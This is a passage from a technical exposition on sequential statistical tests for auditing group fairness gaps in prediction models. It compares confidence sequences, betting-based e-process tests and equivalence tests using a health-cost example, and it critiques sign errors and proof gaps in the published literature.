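Adding the two radii is wasteful, because it allows for both averages being off by the full amount in opposite directions. The auditor can instead apply the adaptive inequality to the paired differences $D_t$. The two people in a pair are independent, so the bounds for their predictions multiply:

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(D_t-\Delta)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}\,e^{\lambda^2/8}=e^{\lambda^2/4}.$$

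The radius for the gap is then $\sqrt2\,r(0.05,n)$, and the compliant model needs about 13,800 pairs. The same argument would halve the 6,660 pairs that Hoeffding's inequality required for a fixed sample, because that calculation used only the range of $D_t$ and not the independence of the two predictions.

The shape of the limit matters too. No limit can be tight at every sample size, so Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, advise tuning it to the sizes that matter for the application. One of their limits, the normal mixture, gives the paired differences a radius of

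$$\frac1n\sqrt{(v+\rho)\,\ln\frac{v+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}},\qquad v=\frac n2 .$$

The auditor chooses $\rho$ before seeing the data. With the best choice for the compliant model, a certificate takes about 5,100 pairs. Even if the auditor chooses poorly and tunes the limit for an audit of 70 pairs, the certificate takes only about 7,100.

### Using the variance

All these intervals allow for the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1, which is 0.5. In the health-cost example, each group's predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.21, if it is the same for both groups. A *variance-adaptive* confidence sequence estimates the standard deviation from the data and is narrower when it is small, without assuming a distribution.

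Howard and colleagues give an explicit 95% sequence for values between 0 and 1, which here are the rescaled differences $X_t=(D_t+1)/2$:

$$\bar X_n\pm\frac{1.7\sqrt{V_n(\ln\ln(2V_n)+3.8)}+3.4\ln\ln(2V_n)+13}{n}.$$

To get $V_n$, the auditor sums the squared differences between each value and the average of the earlier ones, or uses 1 if the sum is less than 1. The square-root term is proportional to the standard deviation, apart from a slowly growing factor. With this sequence, the compliant model needs about 3,600 pairs.

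The remaining terms protect against a misleading estimate of the spread. For the earlier model whose two predictions agree in 95% of pairs, about 31 agreements in a row misled the sequential t-test. It would take about 600 in a row to mislead the sequence above, and the probability of that is less than one in a trillion.

Howard and colleagues tested this kind of protection in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each. Putting the estimated variance directly into a normal-mixture limit produced too many errors when only 1% of the values were 1 and the rest 0. The variance-adaptive sequence stayed within its intended error rate and was only slightly wider than the normal-mixture limit in large samples.

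Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a tighter sequence that is still easy to compute:

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iX_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\pm\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)+\sum_i(X_i-\hat\mu_{i-1})^2\big(-\ln(1-\lambda_i)-\lambda_i\big)}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{i-1}$ is the mean estimated from the earlier data, and $\lambda_i$ depends on the spread estimated from the same data. A small spread allows larger values of $\lambda_i$, which make the interval narrower. The auditor must set each $\lambda_i$ before seeing $X_i$, or the guarantee fails. With the recommended settings and a cap of 1/2 on $\lambda_i$, a certificate requires about 1,200 pairs.

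They get an even narrower sequence by betting against each candidate mean directly, without the exponential bounds behind the formula above. It needs about 1,000 pairs, but the auditor has to compute the interval's endpoints numerically.

| Pairs, or people per group, at a total error of 5% | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFair, one interval per group | 29,500 | 10,500 |
| Same inequality, paired differences | 13,800 | 4,900 |
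| Normal mixture, tuned for the compliant model | 5,100 | 2,000 |
| Howard and colleagues, explicit variance-adaptive formula | 3,600 | 1,700 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, explicit formula | 1,200 | 500 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting | 1,000 | 330 |

These figures are approximate and assume that the sample average equals the true gap. Wald's test needed only about 380 pairs for the compliant model, but it relied on a known normal distribution and failed to certify that model one time in five.

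Variance adaptation also helps when the sample size is fixed. In large samples, the fixed-sample version of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's formula gives a radius close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. By this approximation, the compliant model would need about 740 pairs, compared with 8,200 for Hoeffding's inequality with a 2.5% error probability for each bound.

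All these sequences require known limits on the values, which is a problem for errors in uncapped health costs. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers intervals that don't need these limits and whose width also depends on the variance. Their guarantee is only approximate and becomes accurate as the sample grows, so they would be risky for the model whose predictions usually agree, for the same reason as the t-test.

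### Certifying the largest distributional gap

To certify the largest gap between two whole distributions, the auditor needs intervals that hold at every threshold at once, not just at one chosen beforehand. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, provide them. With probability at least 95%, the observed share of people above every threshold stays within

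$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(en)+8.12}{n}}$$

of the true share, at every sample size $n$. This is about twice the radius of the standard fixed-sample band, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and the ratio grows very slowly.

The auditor builds one band per group, each with a failure probability of 2.5%, which raises the 8.12 to about 8.9. The largest true gap then differs from the largest observed gap by at most the sum of the two radii. The auditor certifies the model when the largest observed gap plus this sum is below the tolerance, and declares a violation when the gap minus this sum is above it. The bands cover all thresholds, so the guarantee still holds when the auditor uses the data to find the worst threshold.

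If the largest observed gap is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.10, certifying the whole distribution takes about 13,000 people per group. That is only about a quarter more than the 10,500 VeriFair needs to reach a decision on a mean gap at the same distance from its tolerance.

The auditor needs to set a separate tolerance for a distributional gap, though. Suppose the compliant model's predictions are roughly normal in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.21 and means 0.02 apart. The largest distributional gap is then about 0.038. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would need about 215,000 people per group.

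A certificate for the gap between two groups also covers the criterion of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, which compares each group with the whole population. A group's difference from the population equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population, so it is always smaller than the gap.

The bands hold for any distribution, as long as the observations are independent draws from it. An auditor can therefore use them for errors in actual costs without capping the costs at $50,000. But with uncapped costs, a limit on the distributional gap no longer limits the gap in mean error, because a few extremely expensive patients can change a group's mean by any amount while barely changing its distribution.

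## The betting test for finding a violation

VeriFair uses the same interval to decide whether a model complies or violates the tolerance. An auditor who only wants to find violations can instead bet directly against the null hypothesis that the model complies, as Chugg and colleagues do. Their test works for classifiers and for regression models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. In its basic form, the null hypothesis is that the two group means are exactly equal.

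### Wealth as evidence

The auditor begins with a wealth of 1. Before each pair of predictions, the auditor uses the earlier pairs to choose a bet $\lambda_t$. The new difference $D_t$ then multiplies the wealth by a payoff:

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda_tD_t),\qquad K_0=1.$$

With a bet of 0.4, a difference of 0.5 raises the wealth by 20% and a difference of −0.5 lowers it by 20%. A negative bet increases the wealth when group 1 has the lower prediction.

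If the group means are equal, the expected payoff is 1 for any bet, so the wealth is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the auditor can reject equality once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha=20$. This argument assumes only that each difference has mean zero given the earlier pairs. The auditor does not need to know the spread or shape of the differences' distribution, and the two predictions in a pair may depend on each other.

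If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, the auditor can draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least $U/\alpha$. A final wealth of 8, for example, leads to rejection 40% of the time. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% as long as the auditor draws only once and then stops collecting data. But two auditors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend to a company accused of a violation.

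The test also works on existing data if the auditor reveals the pairs one at a time. The result then depends on their order, so the auditor should fix a random order beforehand.

### How Online Newton Step sets the bet

For the test of equality, the size of the bet affects only the speed of the test. The wealth grows slowly if the bet is small, but a large bet loses too much when a difference has the opposite sign to the bet. The best fixed bet maximises the average of $\log(1+\lambda D_t)$. For small gaps it is about $\Delta/\mathbb E[D_t^2]$, and the log of the wealth then grows by about $\Delta^2/(2\,\mathbb E[D_t^2])$ per pair. Because $\Delta$ and $\mathbb E[D_t^2]$ are unknown, the auditor must learn the bet from the data.

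Chugg and colleagues use Online Newton Step (ONS), an optimisation method that Cutkosky and Orabona (2018), in *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces*, turned into a betting rule. The first bet is zero. After each pair, the auditor computes

$$z_t=\frac{D_t}{1+\lambda_tD_t},\qquad A_t=1+\sum_{i\le t}z_i^2,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{2}{2-\ln 3}\cdot\frac{z_t}{A_t},$$

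and moves the result to the nearer limit if it falls outside $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$. The constant is about 2.22. The number $z_t$ measures how much a slightly larger bet would have helped on the last pair. Because $A_t$ keeps growing, the adjustments become smaller over time.

Cutkosky and Orabona prove that, up to constants, this rule's wealth is at least $1/\sum D_i^2$ times the wealth from the best fixed bet between −1/2 and 1/2, chosen in hindsight. When the means differ, the best fixed bet's wealth grows exponentially with the number of pairs, while $\sum D_i^2$ grows only linearly.

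Three papers print this rule with sign errors, so the signs are worth checking when implementing it. Cutkosky and Orabona state the rule for a payoff of $1-\lambda g$, where $g$ is the outcome. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021), whose test Chugg and colleagues adapted, prints the same update with a payoff of $1+\lambda g$, so the bets move in the losing direction. The formula of Chugg and colleagues subtracts the previous bet from the adjustment, which makes the bet flip between positive and negative. *Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) also uses ONS with a wrong sign. These errors would destroy most of the power of a test of equality, but they do not cause extra false alarms, because every bet is fair when equality holds. The wealth in Chugg and colleagues' simulations grows as it should, so their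 code presumably has the right signs.

### Adding a tolerance

For the compliance null $|\Delta|\le\varepsilon$, Chugg and colleagues split the capital between two games, one for each direction of the gap. The payoffs are

$$Q_t=1+\lambda_t^Q(D_t-\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_t=1+\lambda_t^R(-D_t-\varepsilon),$$

and ONS sets each bet from the excess over the tolerance instead of from the plain difference. The auditor declares a violation when either game has multiplied its starting capital by $2/\alpha$, which is 40 for a 5% error rate. Each game then causes a false alarm with probability at most 2.5%.

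Unlike with certificates, the error probability has to cover both directions, because either game could produce a false alarm for a compliant model. Declaring a violation when the combined wealth, $(K^Q+K^R)/2$, reaches 20 is slightly better than waiting for either game to reach 40, because the combined wealth has always reached 20 by then, and sometimes earlier. Shekhar and Ramdas combine two games in this way.

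Suppose only positive gaps count in the health-cost example, so the auditor plays only the first game. The table shows four pairs. ONS sets the bets as published, except that the signs are corrected.

| Pair | Difference $D_t$ | Excess over 0.05 | Bet | Wealth afterwards | Next bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
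| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The first pair does not change the wealth because the first bet is zero. It gives $z_1=0.30$ and $A_1=1.09$, so the next bet would be $2.22\times0.30/1.09=0.61$, which the limit reduces to 0.50. The second pair multiplies the wealth by $1+0.5\times0.10=1.05$, and the bet stays at its limit. The third pair multiplies the wealth by $1-0.5\times0.40=0.80$. It gives $z_3=-0.40/0.80=-0.50$ and $A_3=1.35$, so the bet falls by 0.82, to −0.32. The difference on the fourth pair is far above the tolerance, but the wealth falls because the bet is negative.

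### Why the bets must not be negative

That negative bet also breaks the guarantee. For a model with gap $\Delta$, the expected payoff of the first game is

$$1+\lambda_t(\Delta-\varepsilon).$$

The wealth is an e-process for the whole compliance null only if the expected payoff is at most 1 for every $\Delta\le\varepsilon$, which requires $\lambda_t\ge0$. Chugg and colleagues allow any bet between $-1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and use ONS to choose bets between −1/2 and 1/2. Their range ensures that the payoff is never negative. In their proof, they then state that the expected payoff is at most 1, which is false for negative bets when the gap is below the tolerance.

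With a gap of 0.02 and a bet of −0.5, the expected payoff is 1.015. A compliant model's differences tend to fall below 0.05, so ONS would move toward negative bets and the wealth would grow exponentially. At the best fixed negative bet, the wealth reaches 40 after about 750 pairs. A perfectly fair model is as far below the tolerance as the violating model is above it, so the test would flag both after about 270 pairs. With two games, a test that uses the published range would eventually declare a violation for every model.

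Restricting the bets in both games to $[0,\tfrac12]$ fixes this problem. In the table, the fourth bet then becomes zero, the wealth stays at 0.84, and the next bet is 0.46. The restriction hardly affects the test's power, because the best fixed bet against a violating model is positive in the game that detects the violation. All figures below for the tolerance version assume this restriction.

The test of exact equality does not have this problem, because its expected payoff is 1 for bets of either sign. Chugg and colleagues' main experiments used only that test, so they could not have revealed the error.

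### How many pairs a violation takes

For exact equality, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected stopping time is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

when the gap is $\Delta$. They compare this with a lower bound of the order $\sigma^2\log(1/\alpha)/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma^2=\mathbb E[D_t^2]$. In the worst case $\sigma^2$ is close to 1, and the bounds then differ only by a factor of about $\log(1/\Delta^2)$.

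In the health-cost example, $\sigma^2$ is only 0.10 for the violating model, which makes the upper bound pessimistic. Shekhar and Ramdas give a growth rate that accounts for the spread. The log of the wealth grows at a rate of order $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ when the spread is large compared with the gap, and of order $\Delta$ when the spread is small compared with the gap.

Neither formula is suitable for choosing a sample size. The proof by Chugg and colleagues gives an explicit limit of about $\frac{81}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{162}{\Delta^2\alpha}$ pairs, which is about 103,000 for a gap of 0.10 and a 5% error rate. With a fixed bet of 0.5, the test of exact equality would need about 80 pairs.

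With a tolerance, the distance $\Delta-\varepsilon$ replaces $\Delta$ in the upper bound. The best bet shrinks as the gap approaches the tolerance, because each pair offers less to gain while the random variation stays the same. Halving the distance therefore halves the best bet and quadruples the number of pairs needed, as long as the bet is below its limit.

| True gap | Best fixed bet, up to 0.5 | Average pairs to reach a wealth of 40 |
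|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 270 |
| 0.07 | 0.22 | 1,700 |
| 0.06 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| 0.051 | 0.01 | 660,000 |

At a gap of exactly 0.05 the best bet is zero, and at least 95% of audits never end.

ONS needs more pairs than the table shows because it has to find the bet first. For the gap of 0.10, a rough calculation gives about 340 pairs, close to the 330 that the betting confidence sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed.

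If only positive gaps count, the threshold drops to 20 and the best fixed bet needs about 220 pairs. The constrained empirical likelihood test of Tang and colleagues, which fixes the sample size in advance, also needs about 220 pairs for an 80% chance of finding this violation. But an auditor who plans 220 pairs with this test for a gap of 0.10 has only about a 26% chance of finding a gap of 0.07, while the betting test can continue until it finds the violation.

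### Experiments on credit, census and insurance data

Chugg and colleagues compared the test of exact equality with permutation tests on three data sets, each with a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The comparisons use equality of opportunity, so they include only people whose actual outcome was positive.

| Data | Model | Outcome | Groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | Random forest | Default on a loan | With and without university education | 0.034 |
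| US census | Random forest | Public insurance cover | With and without vision problems | 0.09 |
| Health insurance | Logistic regression | Non-repayment | Men (0.235) and women (0.174) | 0.061 |

The paper's main text gives the census gap as about 1.1, which is impossible because two means between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The appendix gives 0.09. The insurance records are synthetic, generated from US census information. Of the three models, the insurance model is the closest to a regression model because it outputs a numerical risk.

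Both baselines run a permutation test after every $k$ observations and continue if it does not reject. One baseline uses the same significance level each time, as a careless auditor might. The other uses $\alpha/2$ for the first test, $\alpha/4$ for the second, and so on, which keeps the total error within $\alpha$. Chugg and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 1% to 10% and ran each test 300 times per setting. To measure false alarms, they made a fair model by adding the gap to every prediction for the group with the lower mean.

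The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within $\alpha$ and almost always stopped sooner than the baselines at a given false-alarm rate. The uncorrected permutation test was faster in a few cases, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. The corrected permutation test was valid but slower than the betting test. The paper shows the stopping times in graphs, not in a table.

The comparison is good evidence against uncorrected repeated testing, but weaker evidence that betting is the best sequential test. The valid baseline uses a strict correction. At $\alpha=5\%$, its tenth test has a significance level of 0.005%, whereas McPherson's constant threshold for ten looks was 1.07%. Chugg and colleagues chose not to include other sequential tests and referred readers to Shekhar and Ramdas for those comparisons.

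The experiments also don't show how the test performs with a tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the credit model would comply, and the insurance model would exceed the limit by only 0.011. If the differences in the insurance data had a standard deviation of 0.3, the best fixed bet would need about 160 pairs to reject exact equality and about 5,500 to show that the gap exceeds 0.05.

### Groups that arrive at different rates

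Deployed models seldom produce predictions in pairs, one from each group, so Chugg and colleagues let the auditor wait until both groups have supplied at least one new prediction. If several have accumulated for one group, the auditor uses their average in the bet. For example, if nine people from group 0 arrive and then one from group 1, the wealth stays the same for the first nine, and the auditor then bets on the tenth person's prediction minus the average of the other nine. This is valid as long as the order of arrival doesn't depend on the predictions.

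The stopping-time results then apply to the number of bets instead of the number of people, so the smaller group determines how long the audit lasts. Averaging offsets some of this delay. In the health-cost example, averaging over nine people from group 0 for each person from group 1 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 0.3 to about 0.22. Detecting the violating model then takes about 200 bets instead of 270, but those bets involve 2,000 people. With more than two groups, the auditor can run several games at once and raise the threshold to account for the number of games.

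### Weighted samples

Auditors often have to use data that someone collected for another purpose. If the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the sample, weights can correct for this. A person with features $x$ from group $b$ gets the weight

$$\omega^b(x)=\frac{\rho^b(x)}{\pi^b(x)},$$

where $\rho^b$ describes how common such people are in the group and $\pi^b$ how often they appear in the sample. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of each group but half of the sample. Their weight is 0.4 and everyone else's is 1.6, and the weighted predictions then have the right mean. The sampling policy may change over time, provided it depends only on earlier data.

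Weights above 1 can push the differences outside $[-1,1]$, so Chugg and colleagues shrink each bet. Their payoff is $1+\lambda_tL_t(\omega_t^0\hat Y_t^0-\omega_t^1\hat Y_t^1)$, where $\hat Y_t^0$ and $\hat Y_t^1$ are the two predictions and $L_t$ is 1 divided by twice the largest possible weight. In the example, $L_t=0.31$ and the effective bet cannot exceed 0.16. They say that shrinking the bets multiplies the stopping time by roughly $1/L$, but $L$ appears squared in their bound, which gives a factor of about $1/L^2$.

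The factor of two in $L_t$ is unnecessary. Both weighted predictions lie between zero and the largest weight, so they can't differ by more than that weight. Dividing by the largest weight alone doubles the permitted bet to 0.31. If the weights leave the spread unchanged, this reduces the number of pairs for the violating model from about 550 to 330 at a tolerance of 0.05.

In an experiment on the insurance data, Chugg and colleagues sampled people by region under three policies. The most uneven policy drew 70% of the sample from the south-west and 5% from the north-east. Under all three, the betting test took longer to stop than it did under uniform sampling, but it still stopped sooner than the corrected permutation test did with a uniform sample.

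When the true population shares are unknown, the auditor can use estimates with known limits on their relative error. The payoff divides one group's weighted prediction by $\delta^{\max}$, the largest possible ratio of estimate to truth, and the other group's by $\delta^{\min}$, the smallest. This understates the gap in the direction the auditor is testing. The bets must again be nonnegative, a condition the paper omits here too. Testing for a gap in the other direction requires a second game with the groups swapped.

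Even modest uncertainty about the weights can hide a violation. Suppose the groups' mean predictions are 0.30 and 0.20 and the estimated shares are accurate, but the auditor knows only that they are within 10% of the truth. The average excess over the tolerance is then

$$\frac{0.30}{1.1}-\frac{0.20}{0.9}-0.05\approx0.0005,$$

instead of 0.05. The test would need millions of pairs to find a gap twice the permitted size.

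### Outputs with no known bound

Payoffs must never be negative, so the bets require a known bound on the differences. Shekhar and Ramdas remove this requirement by applying an S-shaped function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, that maps every difference to a value between −1 and 1. If both groups have the same distribution, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, so the transformed differences have mean zero and the bets are fair.

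This makes it a test of equal distributions, which is stricter than a test of equal means. Suppose a model's error is always 1 in group 0, and in group 1 is 10 for a tenth of people and 0 for the rest. Both means are 1. The difference is 9 in 10% of pairs and −1 in the rest, so its hyperbolic tangent averages about −0.59, and the test would quickly report a violation although the gap in mean error is zero. A tolerance also removes the symmetry, because the differences are not symmetric when a model has a permitted gap of 0.02. To test for gaps in mean error, the auditor therefore still has to cap each person's error.

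Bounded group loss is easier to test because it compares a group's average loss with a fixed ceiling $\zeta$. Losses such as the squared error are never negative, so the payoff $1+\lambda_t(\ell_t-\zeta)$, where $\ell_t$ is the loss for person $t$, stays nonnegative for any bet $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/\zeta$, however large the loss. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the group's average loss is at most $\zeta$. An auditor can therefore look for violations of this criterion without capping health costs.

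### Why the absence of a rejection certifies nothing

The betting test stops only when it finds a violation. Shekhar and Ramdas call such procedures tests of power one, because given enough data they reject a false null with probability 1. In practice the data are limited and can run out before the test finds a violation. With a fixed bet of 0.5 and a threshold of 40, about nine in ten audits of the violating model have not found the violation after 100 pairs, and nearly four in ten have not found it after 270.

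The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how well the auditor bets. An auditor who always bets zero keeps a wealth of 1, so they never raise a false alarm, but they also never find a violation.

Even wealth close to zero is not evidence of compliance, because it can result from betting too much. For example, if the gap is 0.07, the average excess is 0.02 and the best bet is 0.22. A fixed bet of 0.5 then loses about 0.1% of the wealth per pair in the long run, so the wealth shrinks towards zero even though the model exceeds the tolerance.

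An auditor who stops without a rejection can report a lower bound on the gap, which is the smallest tolerance at which wealth in the first game has not reached 20. Tang and colleagues use a similar bound for a fixed sample size. If their bound is above zero but not above the tolerance, they conclude that there is a disparity but not enough evidence of a violation. A lower bound of 0.01 is compatible with a true gap of 0.02 or 0.20, so certifying that the gap is within the tolerance requires an upper bound or a bet against the null hypothesis of a violation.

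## The equivalence test for certifying compliance

When gaps in both directions matter, an auditor must reject the violation null $|\Delta|\ge\varepsilon$ to certify a model. Statisticians call a test of this kind an *equivalence test*. Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades, because they approve a generic drug only if the body absorbs about as much of it as of the original.

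### Schuirmann's two one-sided tests

*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares two methods that drug makers were using. The two one-sided tests procedure splits the violation null into $\Delta\ge\varepsilon$ and $\Delta\le-\varepsilon$, and declares equivalence only if ordinary t-tests, each at the full error rate $\alpha$, reject both. This gives the same verdict as checking whether the ordinary $1-2\alpha$ confidence interval lies inside the tolerance, so a 5% test corresponds to a 90% interval. In the health-cost example, with the normal approximation, an auditor with fewer than 98 pairs cannot certify any model, even if the average difference is exactly zero.

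The power approach tested the hypothesis of no difference. It declared equivalence if the test did not reject that hypothesis and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the tolerance. The power requirement stops very small studies from passing by default, but the rule is still illogical because a more precise estimate can turn a pass into a fail. In Schuirmann's example, the tolerance is 20 units, and an observed difference of 10 passes if its standard error is 6 but fails if its standard error is 2. Under the two one-sided tests, the first case fails and the second passes.

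The power approach does not control the rate of false certificates either. Schuirmann calculated that this rate can reach 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom and 9.6% with 40, and approaches 20% as the sample size grows.

### The minimum of two e-processes

Schuirmann's procedure needs a sample size fixed in advance. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, give a sequential version that replaces each t-test with an e-process. Let $E_t^{+}$ be an e-process against $\Delta\ge\varepsilon$ and $E_t^{-}$ an e-process against $\Delta\le-\varepsilon$. The evidence for compliance is the smaller of the two:

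$$C_t=\min\{E_t^{+},E_t^{-}\}.$$

The auditor certifies the model when $C_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

The proof that $C_t$ is an e-process takes two lines. Suppose the model violates the tolerance in the positive direction, so that $\Delta\ge\varepsilon$. Then for every stopping time $\tau$,

$$\mathbb E[C_\tau]\le\mathbb E[E_\tau^{+}]\le 1,$$

because the minimum is never larger than $E_\tau^{+}$, and $E_t^{+}$ is an e-process for this model. If $\Delta\le-\varepsilon$, the same argument works with $E_\tau^{-}$. By Ville's inequality, a violating model therefore gets a certificate with probability at most $\alpha$.

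The auditor can test each side at the full $\alpha$. The auditor issues a false certificate only if both e-processes reach 20, and the one whose null is true does so with probability at most 5%.

The auditor can certify once each e-process has reached 20 at some point, even if they are not above 20 at the same time, because a false certificate still requires the e-process whose null is true to reach 20. The certificate may come earlier than it would if both had to be above 20 at once, and never later. But the highest values reached so far are not e-processes, so an auditor who wants to combine the evidence with later data has to keep the current values as well.

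### The symmetric z-test and t-test

When the tolerance is the same in both directions, Koobs and Koning turn the two-sided problem into a one-sided one by testing $\Delta^2\ge\varepsilon^2$. If the differences are normal with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the square of the average difference, $\bar D_n^2$, has the same distribution for gaps of $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. The test statistic is the likelihood of $\bar D_n^2$ under a compliant gap, or a mixture of compliant gaps, divided by its likelihood at the tolerance. The theorem of Grünwald and Koolen extends the guarantee from a gap of exactly $\varepsilon$ to all larger ones.

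If the auditor takes zero as the compliant gap, the symmetric statistic and the minimum of the two one-sided likelihood ratios simplify to

$$\frac{e^{n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\cosh(n\varepsilon\bar D_n/\sigma^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{e^{\,n\varepsilon|\bar D_n|/\sigma^2}} .$$

Since $\cosh x$ lies between $\tfrac12e^{|x|}$ and $e^{|x|}$, the symmetric statistic is at least as large as the minimum and at most twice as large. In the health-cost example, if the average difference stays at 0.02, the minimum reaches 20 after about 1,080 pairs and the symmetric statistic after about 830. If the auditor designs both tests for a gap of 0.02 instead of zero, both need about 600 pairs.

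The symmetric t-test does not require a known standard deviation. It uses the squared t-statistic, $n\bar D_n^2/S_n^2$, where $S_n$ is the sample standard deviation, and compares its likelihoods under noncentral F distributions. The tolerance applies to the gap divided by the standard deviation, so a tolerance of $2,500 with a standard deviation of $15,000 becomes one-sixth of a standard deviation. If another model's differences had twice the standard deviation, the same standardised tolerance would permit a gap of $5,000. An auditor whose tolerance is in dollars should therefore use two one-sided t-tests on the original scale, for which Koobs and Koning also give e-values.

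In their simulations, the symmetric t-test beat the minimum at every sample size, with average evidence up to 54% higher and the probability of a certificate up to 16% higher. The true effect was zero, the tolerance was half a standard deviation, and each of the 50,000 runs had up to 50 observations. This problem is much easier than the health-cost audit, where the tolerance is only a sixth of a standard deviation and the gap isn't zero.

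The second set of simulations used normal data with unequal limits of −0.6 and 0.4. In this case, another statistic beats the minimum on any single batch of data. It divides by a weighted average of the likelihoods at the two limits, whereas the minimum divides by the larger of them. However, when Koobs and Koning computed this statistic for each observation and multiplied the results, the product did worse than the minimum at true means of 0 and 0.3.

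This loss can be large, as in the health-cost example. For a single pair, the average of two normal curves centred on −0.05 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, is almost identical to one curve centred on zero. Each pair therefore adds almost no evidence, and certifying a perfectly fair model would take about 16,000 pairs, compared with a few hundred using the minimum. The minimum needs fewer pairs because it accumulates the evidence about each limit separately and combines the two sides only at the end.

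### A version for bounded predictions

The worked examples of Koobs and Koning assume normal data, and the sequential t-test has already been shown to fail badly for a model whose two predictions usually agree. Predictions between 0 and 1 allow a test without this assumption. The following test is a construction from published parts: it combines their minimum with the betting payoffs of Chugg and colleagues and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, turned around so that the auditor bets on a gap smaller than the tolerance:

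$$E_t^{+}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i^{+}(\varepsilon-D_i)\big),\qquad E_t^{-}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i^{-}(\varepsilon+D_i)\big).$$

The auditor chooses each bet before seeing the pair, between 0 and $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. The lower limit is the same as in the test for violations, and the upper limit keeps the payoffs from becoming negative. If $\Delta\ge\varepsilon$, the expected payoff in the first product is $1+\lambda_i^{+}(\varepsilon-\Delta)\le1$, so $E_t^{+}$ is an e-process for every model that violates the tolerance in the positive direction. The second product covers the negative direction.

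For a gap of 0.02, the best fixed bet in the first product is about $0.03/0.0909=0.33$, where 0.0909 is the average of $(\varepsilon-D)^2$. The logarithm of $E_t^{+}$ then grows by about 0.005 per pair and reaches $\ln 20\approx3.0$ after about 600 pairs. The other product reaches the same threshold much sooner, because the gap is 0.07 from the negative limit but only 0.03 from the positive one.

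| True gap | Best fixed bet | Average pairs to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 220 (about 330 for both directions) |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 600 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 1,350 |
| 0.04 | 0.11 | 5,400 |

The auditor doesn't know the gap, so these figures are targets. A bet that is too large can prevent a certificate altogether. With a fixed bet of 0.33, $E_t^{+}$ grows in the long run only if the gap is below about 0.035, so a model with a gap of 0.04 would probably never pass. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth evenly among all fixed bets between 0 and 0.5 and add up the results. The sum is still an e-process, and by a rough calculation it needs about 720 pairs for a gap of 0.02.

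In the earlier example, the model's predictions agree in 95% of pairs and differ by 1 in the rest, so its gap is exactly 0.05. With a bet of 0.33, a false certificate would require 184 agreements in a row at the start, which has a probability below 1 in 10,000. With the largest permitted bet, 59 are enough, and a single disagreement before then reduces the wealth to zero. The probability of a false certificate is therefore 4.85%, just under the guaranteed limit of 5%.

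### Two boundaries and three states

$C_t$ can only lead to a certificate. To detect violations as well, the auditor runs the betting test of the compliance null on the same pairs. Let $V_t$ be the average wealth of its two games, with nonnegative bets. At each step the audit is in one of three states:

- If $C_t$ has reached 20, the auditor certifies the model.
- If $V_t$ has reached 20, the auditor declares a violation.
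- If neither has reached 20, there is no verdict yet.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes a precedent from clinical trials, a "reciprocal" e-process that runs beside the main test of whether a treatment works. It tests the reverse hypothesis, that the treatment has a worthwhile benefit, and the trial can stop for futility when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong.

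With fixed bets, the two thresholds become limits on the average difference. The following figures use bets of 0.33 for the certificate and 0.5 for the violation, and the usual standard deviation of 0.3.

| Pairs so far | Certify if the average is between | Declare a violation if it is beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no certificate possible | ±0.147 |
| 300 | −0.005 and 0.005 | ±0.098 |
| 600 | −0.020 and 0.020 | ±0.085 |
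| 1,000 | −0.026 and 0.026 | ±0.080 |

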